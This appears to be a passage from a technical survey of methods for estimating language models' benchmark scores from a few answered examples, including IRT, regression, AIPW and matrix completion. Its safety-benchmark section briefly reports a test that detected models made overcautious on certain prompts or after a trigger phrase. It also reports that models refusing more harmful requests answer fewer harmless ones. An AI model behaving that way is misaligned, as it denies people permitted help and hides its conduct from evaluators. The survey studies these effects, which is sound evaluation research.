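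IRT has a related problem. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that when an example is too hard for every model, its fitted difficulty drifts towards infinity. As with abilities, software can keep the estimate finite by assuming that extreme values are rare, but the probability of success then depends heavily on that assumption.

Suppose every source model failed the same 100 examples in a benchmark, and a stronger target model solves 30 of them. The estimates miss all 30 successes, so they agree with the target's results on 70% of these examples. A better formula can't raise that agreement, because the 100 columns in the score matrix are identical. A method that uses only the matrix has no basis for estimating these examples differently from one another, except for those the target answers as anchors.

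Such examples are common on hard benchmarks. In the coding experiment by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 earned full credit at least once on 5, 9 and 4 of the 100 tasks, so together they solved at most 18. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 at least once. If the other three had been the sources, at least 29 of those 47 would have had a column of zeros.

More detailed records can separate some of these examples. A source may give the correct answer a probability of 0.3 on one question and 0.01 on another, and still get both wrong. The original Anchor Points method used these probabilities, so its columns still varied when every source was wrong. Success rates over many attempts can serve the same purpose. The text of the examples might also help, although predictors that use text have had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

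#### How the zeros affect the average

Regression on random anchors can leave a stronger target's observed successes out of its estimate. Suppose no source solved 10 of the 50 anchors and the target solves 6 of those 10. The six successes add 12 points to the plain mean. They add nothing in ridge regression, because an anchor with the same result for every source can't explain differences between the sources' scores, and the penalty sets its weight to zero. Kernel ridge regression also leaves them out, since its kernel counts only the anchors that the target and a source both solved. gp-IRT still counts them in its weighted anchor average, which probably helps explain its smaller errors.

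Clustering by right-or-wrong marks puts all the unsolved examples in one cluster with a single anchor, because they have the same record. If they make up 20% of the benchmark, the target's result on that anchor changes the weighted average by 20 points.

#### The pull towards the middle

Regression estimates are too close to the average even when the source and target models are similar. Bowyer and colleagues found that kernel ridge regression tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest, so a plot of estimated against true scores had a slight S shape. They call this a common artifact of regression to the mean.

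The anchors are a noisy measure of the full-benchmark score, so a regression minimizes its average error by pulling extreme results toward the sources' average. Suppose that average is 50% and the regression keeps 80% of any difference from it. If the anchors suggest a score of 60%, the estimate is 58%, which is 2 points lower. If they suggest 85%, the estimate is 78%, which is 7 points lower. This adjustment is sensible when extreme scores are rare among the models being tested, but it is a mistake when every target is stronger than the sources.

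A strong target may also solve every anchor, especially if the anchors are moderately hard for weaker models. Two targets that both do so would get the same estimate, even if their true scores were 85% and 95%. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their anchors for models much better or worse than the sources.

### Similarity, family and strength

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured how closely each target's pattern of right and wrong answers resembled the sources' patterns, by computing Cohen's kappa between the target and each source and averaging over the sources. A target that gets 90% right and a source that gets 60% right would agree on 58% of the examples by chance. If they agree on 66%, their similarity is (0.66 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.19.

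Targets with lower similarity tended to have larger errors under nearly every method except the plain mean. For ridge regression on random anchors, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance, so similarity is a weak predictor of the error for any one target. Similarity also mixes differences in which examples the models solve with differences in how many they solve. In the example above, agreement can't exceed 70% even if the target solves everything the source solves, so similarity can't exceed 0.29.

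Bowyer and colleagues came closer to separating the two by holding out whole families of models. In each run they removed one of five families (Qwen, Google's models, IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and 01.AI's models) from the sources and used it as the target group. The error of mRMR anchors with kernel ridge regression stayed at 1.5 points. The error of gp-IRT rose from 1.8 to 2.1, and that of the weighted average of Anchor Points rose from 3.4 to 4.2.

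An unfamiliar developer therefore seems to matter much less than an unfamiliar level of ability, at least when estimating full-benchmark scores. The test may be a little too easy, though, because a held-out family may still have had modified versions among the source models. Public leaderboards list these versions under other names, such as Smaug, a version of Llama 3.

Using only the strongest available models as sources doesn't solve the problem either, because they provide few failures to learn from. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared weak, strong and mixed groups of sources for REPCORE, their method for benchmarks with few source models. With 50 anchors on MMLU-Pro, the full-benchmark error was 4.3 points for the mixed group, 4.9 for the weak and 7.0 for the strong. The order was the same on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, with errors of 4.0, 5.1 and 5.7.

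### AIPW: correcting the average

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method in either study that beat the plain mean on average for stronger targets. It begins with a predicted result for every example, from a ridge regression that relates the target's results on the anchors to the sources' results. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt then correct the average prediction by the average mistake on the anchors:

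estimate = (1/N) Σ ŝ(x) + (1/n) Σ [s(x) − ŝ(x)]

The first sum runs over all N examples and the second over the n anchors. Here ŝ(x) is the predicted result on example x, and s(x) is the target's actual result. The formula in their paper looks different but is algebraically equal.

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 examples, every source solves the 500 easy ones and fails the 500 hard ones. A stronger target solves all the easy examples and 200 of the hard ones, so its true score is 70%. For simplicity, the prediction for each example is the sources' average result, which is 1 for the easy examples and 0 for the hard ones. The average prediction is therefore 50%.

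The evaluator draws 50 random anchors and happens to get 28 easy and 22 hard ones. The target solves all 28 easy anchors and 9 of the hard ones:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Average prediction, all 1,000 examples | 50% |
| Average prediction, 50 anchors | 28 / 50 = 56% |
| Target's result, 50 anchors | 37 / 50 = 74% |
| Correction | 74 − 56 = +18 points |
| AIPW estimate | 50 + 18 = 68% |

The plain mean, 74%, is too high because the sample contains too many easy examples. AIPW allows for that and comes within 2 points of the true score. It also avoids the sources' bias, because the correction uses the target's own answers.

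However, the correction is a single number for the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show which hard examples the target solves. Adding 0.18 to every prediction gives 1.18 for the easy examples and 0.18 for the hard ones, which leaves the right-or-wrong estimates unchanged. The target solves 191 of the 478 hard examples it hasn't answered, but the estimates count all 191 as failures. The estimates match the target's actual results on 80% of the 950 unanswered examples, both before and after the correction.

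The ridge regression gives every hard example the same prediction because they all have the same inputs. If the penalty is small, that prediction is about 9 / 22 = 0.41, which is a good estimate of the target's success rate on hard examples and brings the estimated score to about 70%. But 0.41 is below 0.5, so every hard example still counts as a failure. If the target had solved 13 of the 22 hard anchors, every hard example would count as a success.

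AIPW is a consistent estimator, which means that its estimate approaches the true score as the number of random anchors grows, however poor the predictions are. Good predictions only reduce the noise. Compared with the plain mean, they cut the variance by a share of up to

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results on single examples. With ρ = 0.5 and a benchmark much larger than the anchor set, the variance falls by 25% and the typical error by 13%.

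The formula also gives a rough estimate of how accurate the per-example predictions were. With 50 anchors, AIPW had 30% less error than the plain mean for similar targets and 13% less for stronger ones. If n/N is small, these reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.7 and 0.5 between predicted and actual results. The predictions apparently got worse for stronger targets but were still useful. These correlations are back-calculated from averages over 19 benchmarks, and Zhang, Dorner and Hardt didn't measure per-example agreement directly.

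AIPW improves modestly on the plain mean. In their study, it beat the plain mean on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with 50 anchors, but the gain shrank to 2% with 200 anchors. In the test by Bowyer and colleagues, the confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 anchors had a lower average error than the plain mean of 100 examples, but a higher one for the targets least similar to the sources.

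### Correlations that come from answer habits

The estimates can also fail for a target that is no stronger than the sources. Results on two examples may correlate because the examples require the same skill, or because they have the same correct answer and some models favour that answer. The second kind of correlation doesn't hold for a target without that bias.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found this pattern in the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 examples from BIG-Bench Hard. They extended the Rasch model, which predicts success from ability and difficulty alone, by placing every model and every example on a two-dimensional map:

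ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β − d

Here θ is the model's overall performance, β is the example's easiness, and d is the distance between the model and the example on the map. A model does better on examples close to it than you would expect from its overall performance. Examples near each other on the map are relatively easy for the same models.

In many tasks, examples with the same correct answer grouped together. In the Navigation task, which asks whether a series of steps leads back to the start, the 145 examples with the answer "No" formed one group and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another. Luo and colleagues measured how often an example's ten nearest neighbours in the same task shared its correct answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is always. The score was 0.96 for yes-or-no questions, 0.89 for true-or-false questions and 0.37 for questions answered with a letter.

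Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, shows what this can do to an estimate:

| Model | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 |

Suppose an evaluator uses one "Yes" anchor and one "No" anchor and copies the result on each to all the examples with the same correct answer. For BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma, agreement is 100%, because each performs exactly as if it gave the same answer every time. Usually, calme solves both anchors. The estimate is then "right" for every example, and agreement is 92%, no better than a constant rule. If calme fails the "Yes" anchor and solves the "No" anchor, agreement drops to 51%.

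Anchors can therefore look much more informative than they are for a competent target model when a benchmark's records include many weak models that strongly favor certain answers. This concern applies to the 2023 results of Vivek and colleagues, because many of their source and target models seem to have given the same answer to every question.

The way evaluators score answers also affects these groups. In a separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only whether they scored the probability of the option's label, such as "B", or of its text. Scoring the labels strengthened the grouping by correct answer. Source records made with one scoring rule may therefore poorly predict the results of a target scored with another.

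Simple label preference does not fully explain this, though. When Luo and colleagues reassigned the labels but kept the options in the same order, the models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same label only 19%. Examples with different correct answers may also differ in content, so some of the grouping could reflect skill.

An evaluator could give each source an explicit effect for each correct answer, so that these habits account for less of the remaining correlations. With effects for every combination of task and answer, the grouping of yes-or-no questions fell from 0.96 to 0.11. The map still helped predict single results. In a test on 100 models, Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the results and predicted them from the rest. Adding the map to the task-and-answer effects lowered the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.105. Because they used about 90% of the results to make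 these predictions, the test doesn't show whether a few anchors would be enough to place a new target on the map.

Models' habits can't simply be subtracted from their scores. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated label effects from 17 models' scores, the rank correlation between the models' ranking and the one obtained by scoring option text fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

### TailoredBench: anchors chosen for each target

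If some sources have different habits from the target, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. TailoredBench, the method that *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) introduced, does this separately for each target:

1. It clusters the examples by all the sources' results, and the target answers ten shared anchors.
2. It compares the target with every source on these ten examples and keeps the nearest sources. On GSM8K it kept 40.
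3. It clusters the benchmark again using only the results of those sources. The ten shared anchors stay, and the target answers 10 to 30 new ones.
4. It estimates each unanswered example from the anchor of its cluster, adjusting for how hard the two examples are for the chosen sources.

The adjustment in the last step is

estimate = (target's result on the anchor + 0.5) × (r + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5) − 0.5

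where r is the chosen sources' average result on the unanswered example and r₀ is their average on the anchor. If r is 0.6, r₀ is 0.8 and the target solved the anchor, the estimate is 1.5 × 1.1 / 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.77. If the target failed the anchor, the formula gives −0.08, which is below the possible range.

The table compares TailoredBench with the best of three alternatives (random examples, Anchor Points and gp-IRT) on each benchmark. It shows the mean absolute error, in percentage points, of full-benchmark scores estimated from 30 answers per target model.

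| Benchmark | Best alternative | TailoredBench |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| HellaSwag | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| WinoGrande | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| POPE (objects in images) | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Across all the tests with 20 to 40 answers, TailoredBench reduced error by an average of 31%. Its advantage shrank with larger anchor sets. On HellaSwag, its error was 1.6 points with 50 answers, compared with 2.6 for gp-IRT, but with 150 answers both had an error of 1.2. The comparison didn't include ridge regression on random anchors.

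The selection finds related models. On GSM8K, it kept an average of 7.0 Llama and 5.3 Mistral models for Llama targets, and 3.7 Llama and 6.7 Mistral models for Mistral targets. This should help when the target is a new version of a known model, but if the target has no close relatives, the selection still picks the nearest source models available, however different they are.

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* split the sources and targets at random, so its results don't show whether the method works for stronger targets, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Suppose none of the chosen sources solved any of 100 particular examples. Those examples then have identical records and land in the same cluster. When the anchor is one of them, r and r₀ are both 0 and the formula copies the target's result on that anchor to the other 99, so a target that solves 30 of the 100 is estimated to solve all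 or none of them. The paper also doesn't report how often the estimates for single examples match the target's actual results, even though the method produces an estimate for each one.

### Safety tests, where failures are rare

Safety benchmarks have the same problem in reverse, because most models behave safely on most prompts. Many columns therefore contain only successes, and on those prompts the estimate for a new target is "safe" however it would behave. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* analyses records in which 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 conversations where people try to provoke harmful answers. For those 67, always predicting "safe" gives more than 95% agreement but finds no failures.

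The paper discards prompts on which the variance between models is 0.01 or less. With 77 models, a single failure gives a variance of about 0.013, so the rule removes exactly the prompts on which every model got the same result. This suits the paper's purpose of ranking models, but it also removes the prompts that every earlier model handled safely, on which a new model's failure would be most surprising.

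Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed prompts on which every model got the same result before fitting IRT models to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Rare failures made the fits unstable. They split the language models in half and picked the 25 prompts that best separated safer from less safe models in one half. In the other half, these prompts kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these shares to 68% and 76%.

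They then estimated full-benchmark scores for a random quarter of the models, and the selected prompts gave better estimates than random sets of the same size. As with capability benchmarks, a random split doesn't test the estimates on unfamiliar models. A small sample can also miss rare failures. A model that scores 97% on 1,000 prompts fails 30 of them, and a random sample of 50 prompts would include none of those failures about one time in five.

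Models that do better on one safety test can also do worse on another. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench tended to answer fewer of the harmless but suspicious-looking ones in OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. An estimator that treats safety as one ability would predict that a very cautious target does well on both.

IRT can detect some unfamiliar targets with a person-fit statistic, which compares the target's pattern of answers with the patterns that are likely at its estimated ability. In the earlier Rasch example with five anchors, solving only the three hardest gives the same ability estimate as solving only the three easiest, but is about 400 times less likely.

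Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested such a statistic on 196 HarmBench prompts. They instructed models to be extra cautious on only some of the prompts, either those in the model's weakest category of harm or those that followed a trigger phrase. With a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught at least 80% of these cases. A small set of anchors would give a weaker signal, and a stronger target model that solves every anchor would look normal.

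## Incomplete records, 2026

Most of the methods so far, including Anchor Points and ridge regression, start from source models with a result on every example. Researchers usually took these results from a leaderboard that had run every model on every example. Elsewhere, evaluators run different models on different benchmarks, and sometimes on different samples of the same benchmark.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared repository of evaluation results from leaderboards, papers and evaluation software logs. In May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, mostly with only average scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the part with per-example records, which covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Evaluators had run only 15% of the possible combinations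 of model and benchmark, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. Without a shared benchmark, an evaluator can't count how often two models agree, and so can't find the nearest source by comparing results.

Models are mostly missing results for whole benchmarks, not for scattered examples within them. On 26 of the 33 benchmarks with at least two models, the models had answered essentially the same examples. The score matrix for one benchmark is therefore usually complete, but it has few rows, since 15% of 165 models is about 25 sources. The other seven benchmarks are contests, such as one based on Wordle, in which the questions a model gets depend on its match-ups. On these benchmarks, two models shared between 27% and 66% of their examples on average.

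Records from different evaluators can also conflict. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, whose published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% differ because the evaluators used different software. They also reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the result on each example with the official one. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the results matched. On another benchmark, they couldn't compare results because a change in row order had made the same selection procedure pick different examples. Anyone merging records has to match examples by their content because their position in a file is unreliable.

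### Low-rank logistic factorisation

Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, and Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, fill the gaps with the same formula. It gives each model i a short vector uᵢ, and each example j a vector vⱼ with equally many entries. Multiplying matching entries and adding up the products gives the log-odds of success, so the probability of a right answer is

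p = 1 / (1 + e^(−uᵢ · vⱼ))

The method is called low-rank because the rank of the table of log-odds can't exceed the length of the vectors. To fit the vectors, Tolochinsky and colleagues minimise

(average of −ln q over the observed cells) + λ / (2(M + N)) · (sum of all squared entries)

where q is the probability the formula gives to the result that actually occurred, M is the number of models and N is the number of examples. A blank cell adds nothing to the average, so the fit doesn't treat it as a failure. The last term keeps the entries small. Without it, a perfectly consistent record would push them towards infinity, as a perfect score does to an ability estimate.

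In this invented matrix, half the cells are blank:

| | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1 | 1 | | |
| Source B | | 0 | 1 | |
| Source C | | | 0 | 0 |
| Source D | 0 | | | 1 |

If each vector has only one entry and λ is 0.2, the best fit gives 1.48 to sources A and C and to examples 1 and 2, and −1.48 to the other sources and examples. For source A on example 1, the log-odds are 1.48 × 1.48 = 2.2, which is a probability of 90%. For A on example 3, which it did not answer, the log-odds are −2.2, which is a probability of 10%. Sources A and C have no example in common, but the fit gives them the same number because B failed an example that A solved and solved one that C failed.

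Without such connections the method can't work. Suppose one group of models has answered only algebra questions and another group only law questions. Reversing the sign of every number for the law group's models and examples leaves all the products within that group unchanged. But it reverses every prediction of how the algebra models would do on law, and both versions fit the records equally well.

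#### Relation to ability models

The Rasch model is a special case of factorisation. If each model has the vector (θ, 1) and each example has (1, −b), their product is θ − b. A model with several abilities, as in *tinyBenchmarks*, likewise needs one more entry than it has abilities. IRT software can also fit only the observed cells, so factorisation isn't the only method that tolerates gaps. It differs from IRT in that all the entries are free, and nobody tries to interpret them as abilities or difficulties.

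The vectors can also be much longer. Tolochinsky and colleagues used 100 entries, a number chosen by cross-validation on about 2,200 older models, whereas *tinyBenchmarks* tried at most 15 abilities. Vivek and colleagues found ranks of 2 to 7 in 2023, but they used 87 model-prompt pairs on simple classification tasks, and those ranks evidently don't apply to right-or-wrong results on MMLU-Pro.

#### What a few answers from a new model add

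For each new target, both methods keep the example vectors fixed and estimate only the target's vector. Wu and colleagues start with the average and spread of the sources' vectors and update the estimate after each answer. In the invented matrix, the sources' average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.48. If the target solves example 2, the most probable value of its vector moves from 0 to 0.78, and its estimated chance of solving example 1 rises from 50% to 76%. If it then fails example 4, that chance rises to 83%, but if it solves example 4, the two answers cancel out and the chance returns to 50%.

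A few answers can't fully determine a longer vector. Tolochinsky and colleagues first run each target on 64 examples, too few to fix the 100 entries in its vector, so the penalty determines the rest. The target's answers don't change the example vectors. They help with later targets only if the evaluator adds them to the records and refits everything.

### Predicting hidden cells

The direct test of a completed matrix is to hide some known results and predict them. Wu and colleagues do this for single examples, but only to choose the vector length and the penalty. Their main results, like those of Tolochinsky and colleagues, concern full-benchmark scores.

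*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports errors on hidden cells, but each cell is a model's score on a whole benchmark. The table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and 2,604 public scores fill 23.3% of it. A low-rank method recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Running a new model on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Two factors gave the best predictions, so whole-benchmark scores have a much simpler structure than the results on single examples that they summarise.

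### CollabEval

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, estimate full-benchmark scores with a different kind of matrix completion, which works on the scores themselves instead of log-odds:

1. Fill each blank in a model's row with the average of that row.
2. Find the closest table of rank 1 and copy its values into the blanks. Repeat with ranks 2, 4 and 8, then four times with rank 16.
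3. Do all this ten times, each time hiding a different tenth of the examples the targets have answered. Every known result then has a prediction that was made without it.
4. Average the predictions for each target over the whole benchmark, and correct that average by the mean mistake on the answered examples, as in AIPW.

The per-example predictions are therefore only an intermediate step. They are given a weight estimated from the data, which shrinks towards zero if they are useless. Fisch and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of examples and answers grow, their 90% confidence intervals contain the true score at least 90% of the time. With the best weight, the estimate's variance is never higher than that of the random-sample mean. Neither result requires the score matrix to be low-rank, but the coverage proof requires the predictions to stabilise as data accumulate.

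CollabEval was tested on five benchmarks, including MMLU, SWE-bench and a translation test in 55 languages. When target models had answered a small share of the examples, its intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than those of the random-sample mean. Narrowing an interval by 20% with random sampling would take about 1.6 times as many answers. The saving was smaller when the models had answered a larger share. CollabEval needed about 45% of the examples to match the precision of a plain mean on 60%.

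Averaging the completed row without the correction sometimes gave larger errors than the plain mean. CollabEval also had lower errors than a version that predicted each result from the sources' average on that example. This suggests that matrix completion captures information specific to the target, which few of the earlier comparisons could show.

#### What the intervals imply about single examples

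Fisch and colleagues don't report agreement, but their variance formula permits a rough calculation. If a target has answered a share p of the examples, and ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results on single examples, then

(width of the interval) / (width for the plain mean) = √(1 − (1 − p)ρ²)

The table applies this to their results at p = 0.5 for several ways of completing the matrix. The IRT model is the two-parameter one.

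| Benchmark | Completion method | Interval narrower by | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | IRT | 1.7% | 0.26 |
| MMLU | Low-rank | 10.6% | 0.63 |
| MMLU | Neural network | 15.0% | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench | IRT | 5.9% | 0.48 |
| SWE-bench | Low-rank | 10.5% | 0.63 |
| SWE-bench | Neural network | 11.2% | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.63 means that the predictions account for about 40% of the variance in single results. They are useful but far from reliable on each example, even though the targets had already answered half the benchmark. The large gap between IRT and the other methods on MMLU may also overstate the other methods' advantage, because the six MMLU targets include small, old models such as Pythia-2.8B, which probably guess on most questions. A single ability score predicts little about such a model, while a more flexible method can detect a tendency to choose particular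 letters.

### Finding the best of many models

Tolochinsky and colleagues want to know which of many models is best, and don't need an accurate score for the others. Their method, PULSE, treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best slot machine while wasting few coins on the rest. It first runs every candidate on 64 random examples. Then it repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest value of

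(estimated score) + √(a / number of answers)

and runs that candidate on 64 more. The second term favours candidates with few answers, whose scores are still uncertain, and the constant a sets how strongly. When the budget runs out, the candidate with the highest estimated score wins.

The method uses predictions from the low-rank factorisation only to estimate the score. This estimate combines the known results, the predictions for the remaining examples and a correction based on the newest answers. Each one-step estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, because the new examples are drawn at random.

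Tolochinsky and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance of picking the best model with a given budget. The bound is 1 minus the sum of failure terms, one for each candidate and each possible number of turns. With a = 1, the value used in the experiments, the term for a candidate's first turn is at least 1.7, so for 1,000 candidates the bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing. The case for PULSE therefore depends on the measured savings.

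The experiments used existing records, with about 2,200 older models as sources and 2,200 newer ones as candidates. From the candidates, Tolochinsky and colleagues formed groups of 1,000 strong models in which the best led the second by about 1, 2 or 3 points. To find the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than the same bandit without predictions. A third version, which used the predictions without correcting them, did worst in every group and at every budget. The completed rows were evidently good enough to reduce noise, but too biased to identify the best model without correction.

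### How much history is enough

CollabEval and PULSE can both handle gaps in the targets' rows, but they were tested with nearly complete records for the source models. Wu and colleagues tested incomplete source records. Their method, Factorized Active Querying, uses the factorisation both to estimate one target's score and to choose its questions. It favours questions with a predicted chance of a correct answer near 50% and those whose answers would be most informative about the target's vector, but it gives every question some chance of selection so that the correction still works. The proof guarantees correct coverage of the confidence intervals only as the number of answers grows. In the experiments, 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time for both old and new targets.

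With complete records from about 2,200 older models, the method was as precise as random sampling with four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 answers gave an interval as narrow as random sampling would give with about 7,500. The method also did 1.8 to 2.4 times as well as the best of several simpler methods, some of which used the older models' average result on each question.

Wu and colleagues then deleted source results at random. With between 12% and 42% of the results left, the method still clearly beat the simpler methods. With 0.1% left, which is about two recorded answers per question, it was still slightly better except at the two largest budgets.

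Randomly deleted results are easier to handle than the gaps in real records. Evaluators may skip hard benchmarks for weak models, and the vectors for those questions would come only from strong models. Helm and colleagues note that whether anyone has run a model on a benchmark depends on the model's developer, its release date and how well people expect it to do. They also delete results at random in their experiments.

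### Comparing what models write

Two models that have answered different questions have no results to compare, but they may have answered similar ones. The Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS), the method that Helm and colleagues introduced, compares the text of the models' responses. An embedding model turns every question and response into a list of numbers. For multiple-choice questions, the response is the text of the chosen option, since a bare letter carries no meaning. The similarity of models i and k is then

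A(i, k) = Σ (question similarity × response similarity) / Σ (question similarity)

where both sums run over every pairing of a question that i answered with one that k answered. Suppose model i has answered one question and model k two others, with question similarities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the response similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, then A = (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.74. The response to the more similar question decides almost everything. An older method by some of the same researchers, DKPS, counts only identical questions and would have nothing to compare here.

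The squared distance between two models is A(i, i) + A(k, k) − 2A(i, k). Multidimensional scaling uses these distances to assign each model eight coordinates. PKPS estimates a target's score on a task by averaging the scores of the five nearest models, giving closer ones more weight. Helm and colleagues exclude models from the target's own developer so that the estimate can't rely on a near-copy of the target.

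PKPS was tested on 93 models and 18 tasks from the HELM-Lite benchmark, which has no connection with the paper's lead author, and on 45 models and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. Each model answered a separate random set of questions. The table shows the mean absolute error of the estimated task score, in percentage points, when the target model answers one or eight questions per task. The sample score is the model's mean score on the questions it answered. These errors do not measure accuracy on single examples.

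| Method | HELM, 1 question | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample score | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| IRT | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| DKPS | 17.1 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| PKPS | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| PKPS and sample score combined | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

With one question per task, PKPS has less than half the error of the sample score on HELM and less than a third on Every Eval Ever. But on HELM, PKPS uses the responses to all 18 questions to place the target, while the sample score for each task depends on a single answer.

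With eight questions per task on HELM, the plain sample score has an error of 9.2 points, compared with 10.9 for PKPS alone. More answers reduce the noise in the sample score, but they can't remove the error PKPS introduces by replacing the target's score with its neighbours' scores. A weighted average of the two methods lowers the error to 7.3 points.

The IRT figures are a weak test of ability models because Helm and colleagues estimated the difficulties only from the largest block of questions that the same models had all answered. Such a block is small when every model gets different questions. They also didn't include a factorisation fitted to all the observed individual results, which would have been the closest competitor.

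PKPS also needs more past results than the paper's title suggests. The sources' responses can be few and scattered, but in these tests the neighbours' task scores came from complete runs. In a separate test, Helm and colleagues hid half of the task scores and estimated targets' scores on tasks the targets had never attempted. With ten models from Every Eval Ever, PKPS had an error of 8.1 points, compared with 10.9 for the low-rank method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos. With all 93 HELM models, the errors were nearly equal, at 10.4 for PKPS and 10.5 for the low-rank method.

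PKPS produces no per-example estimates. An evaluator could estimate the target's result on each example by copying or averaging the neighbours' recorded results on it. This would be the nearest-source baseline of 2023 with a different measure of nearness. That baseline was hard to beat when the sources included a close relative of the target, and comparing responses could find such a relative even if the two models had never answered the same question. Helm and colleagues did not test this.
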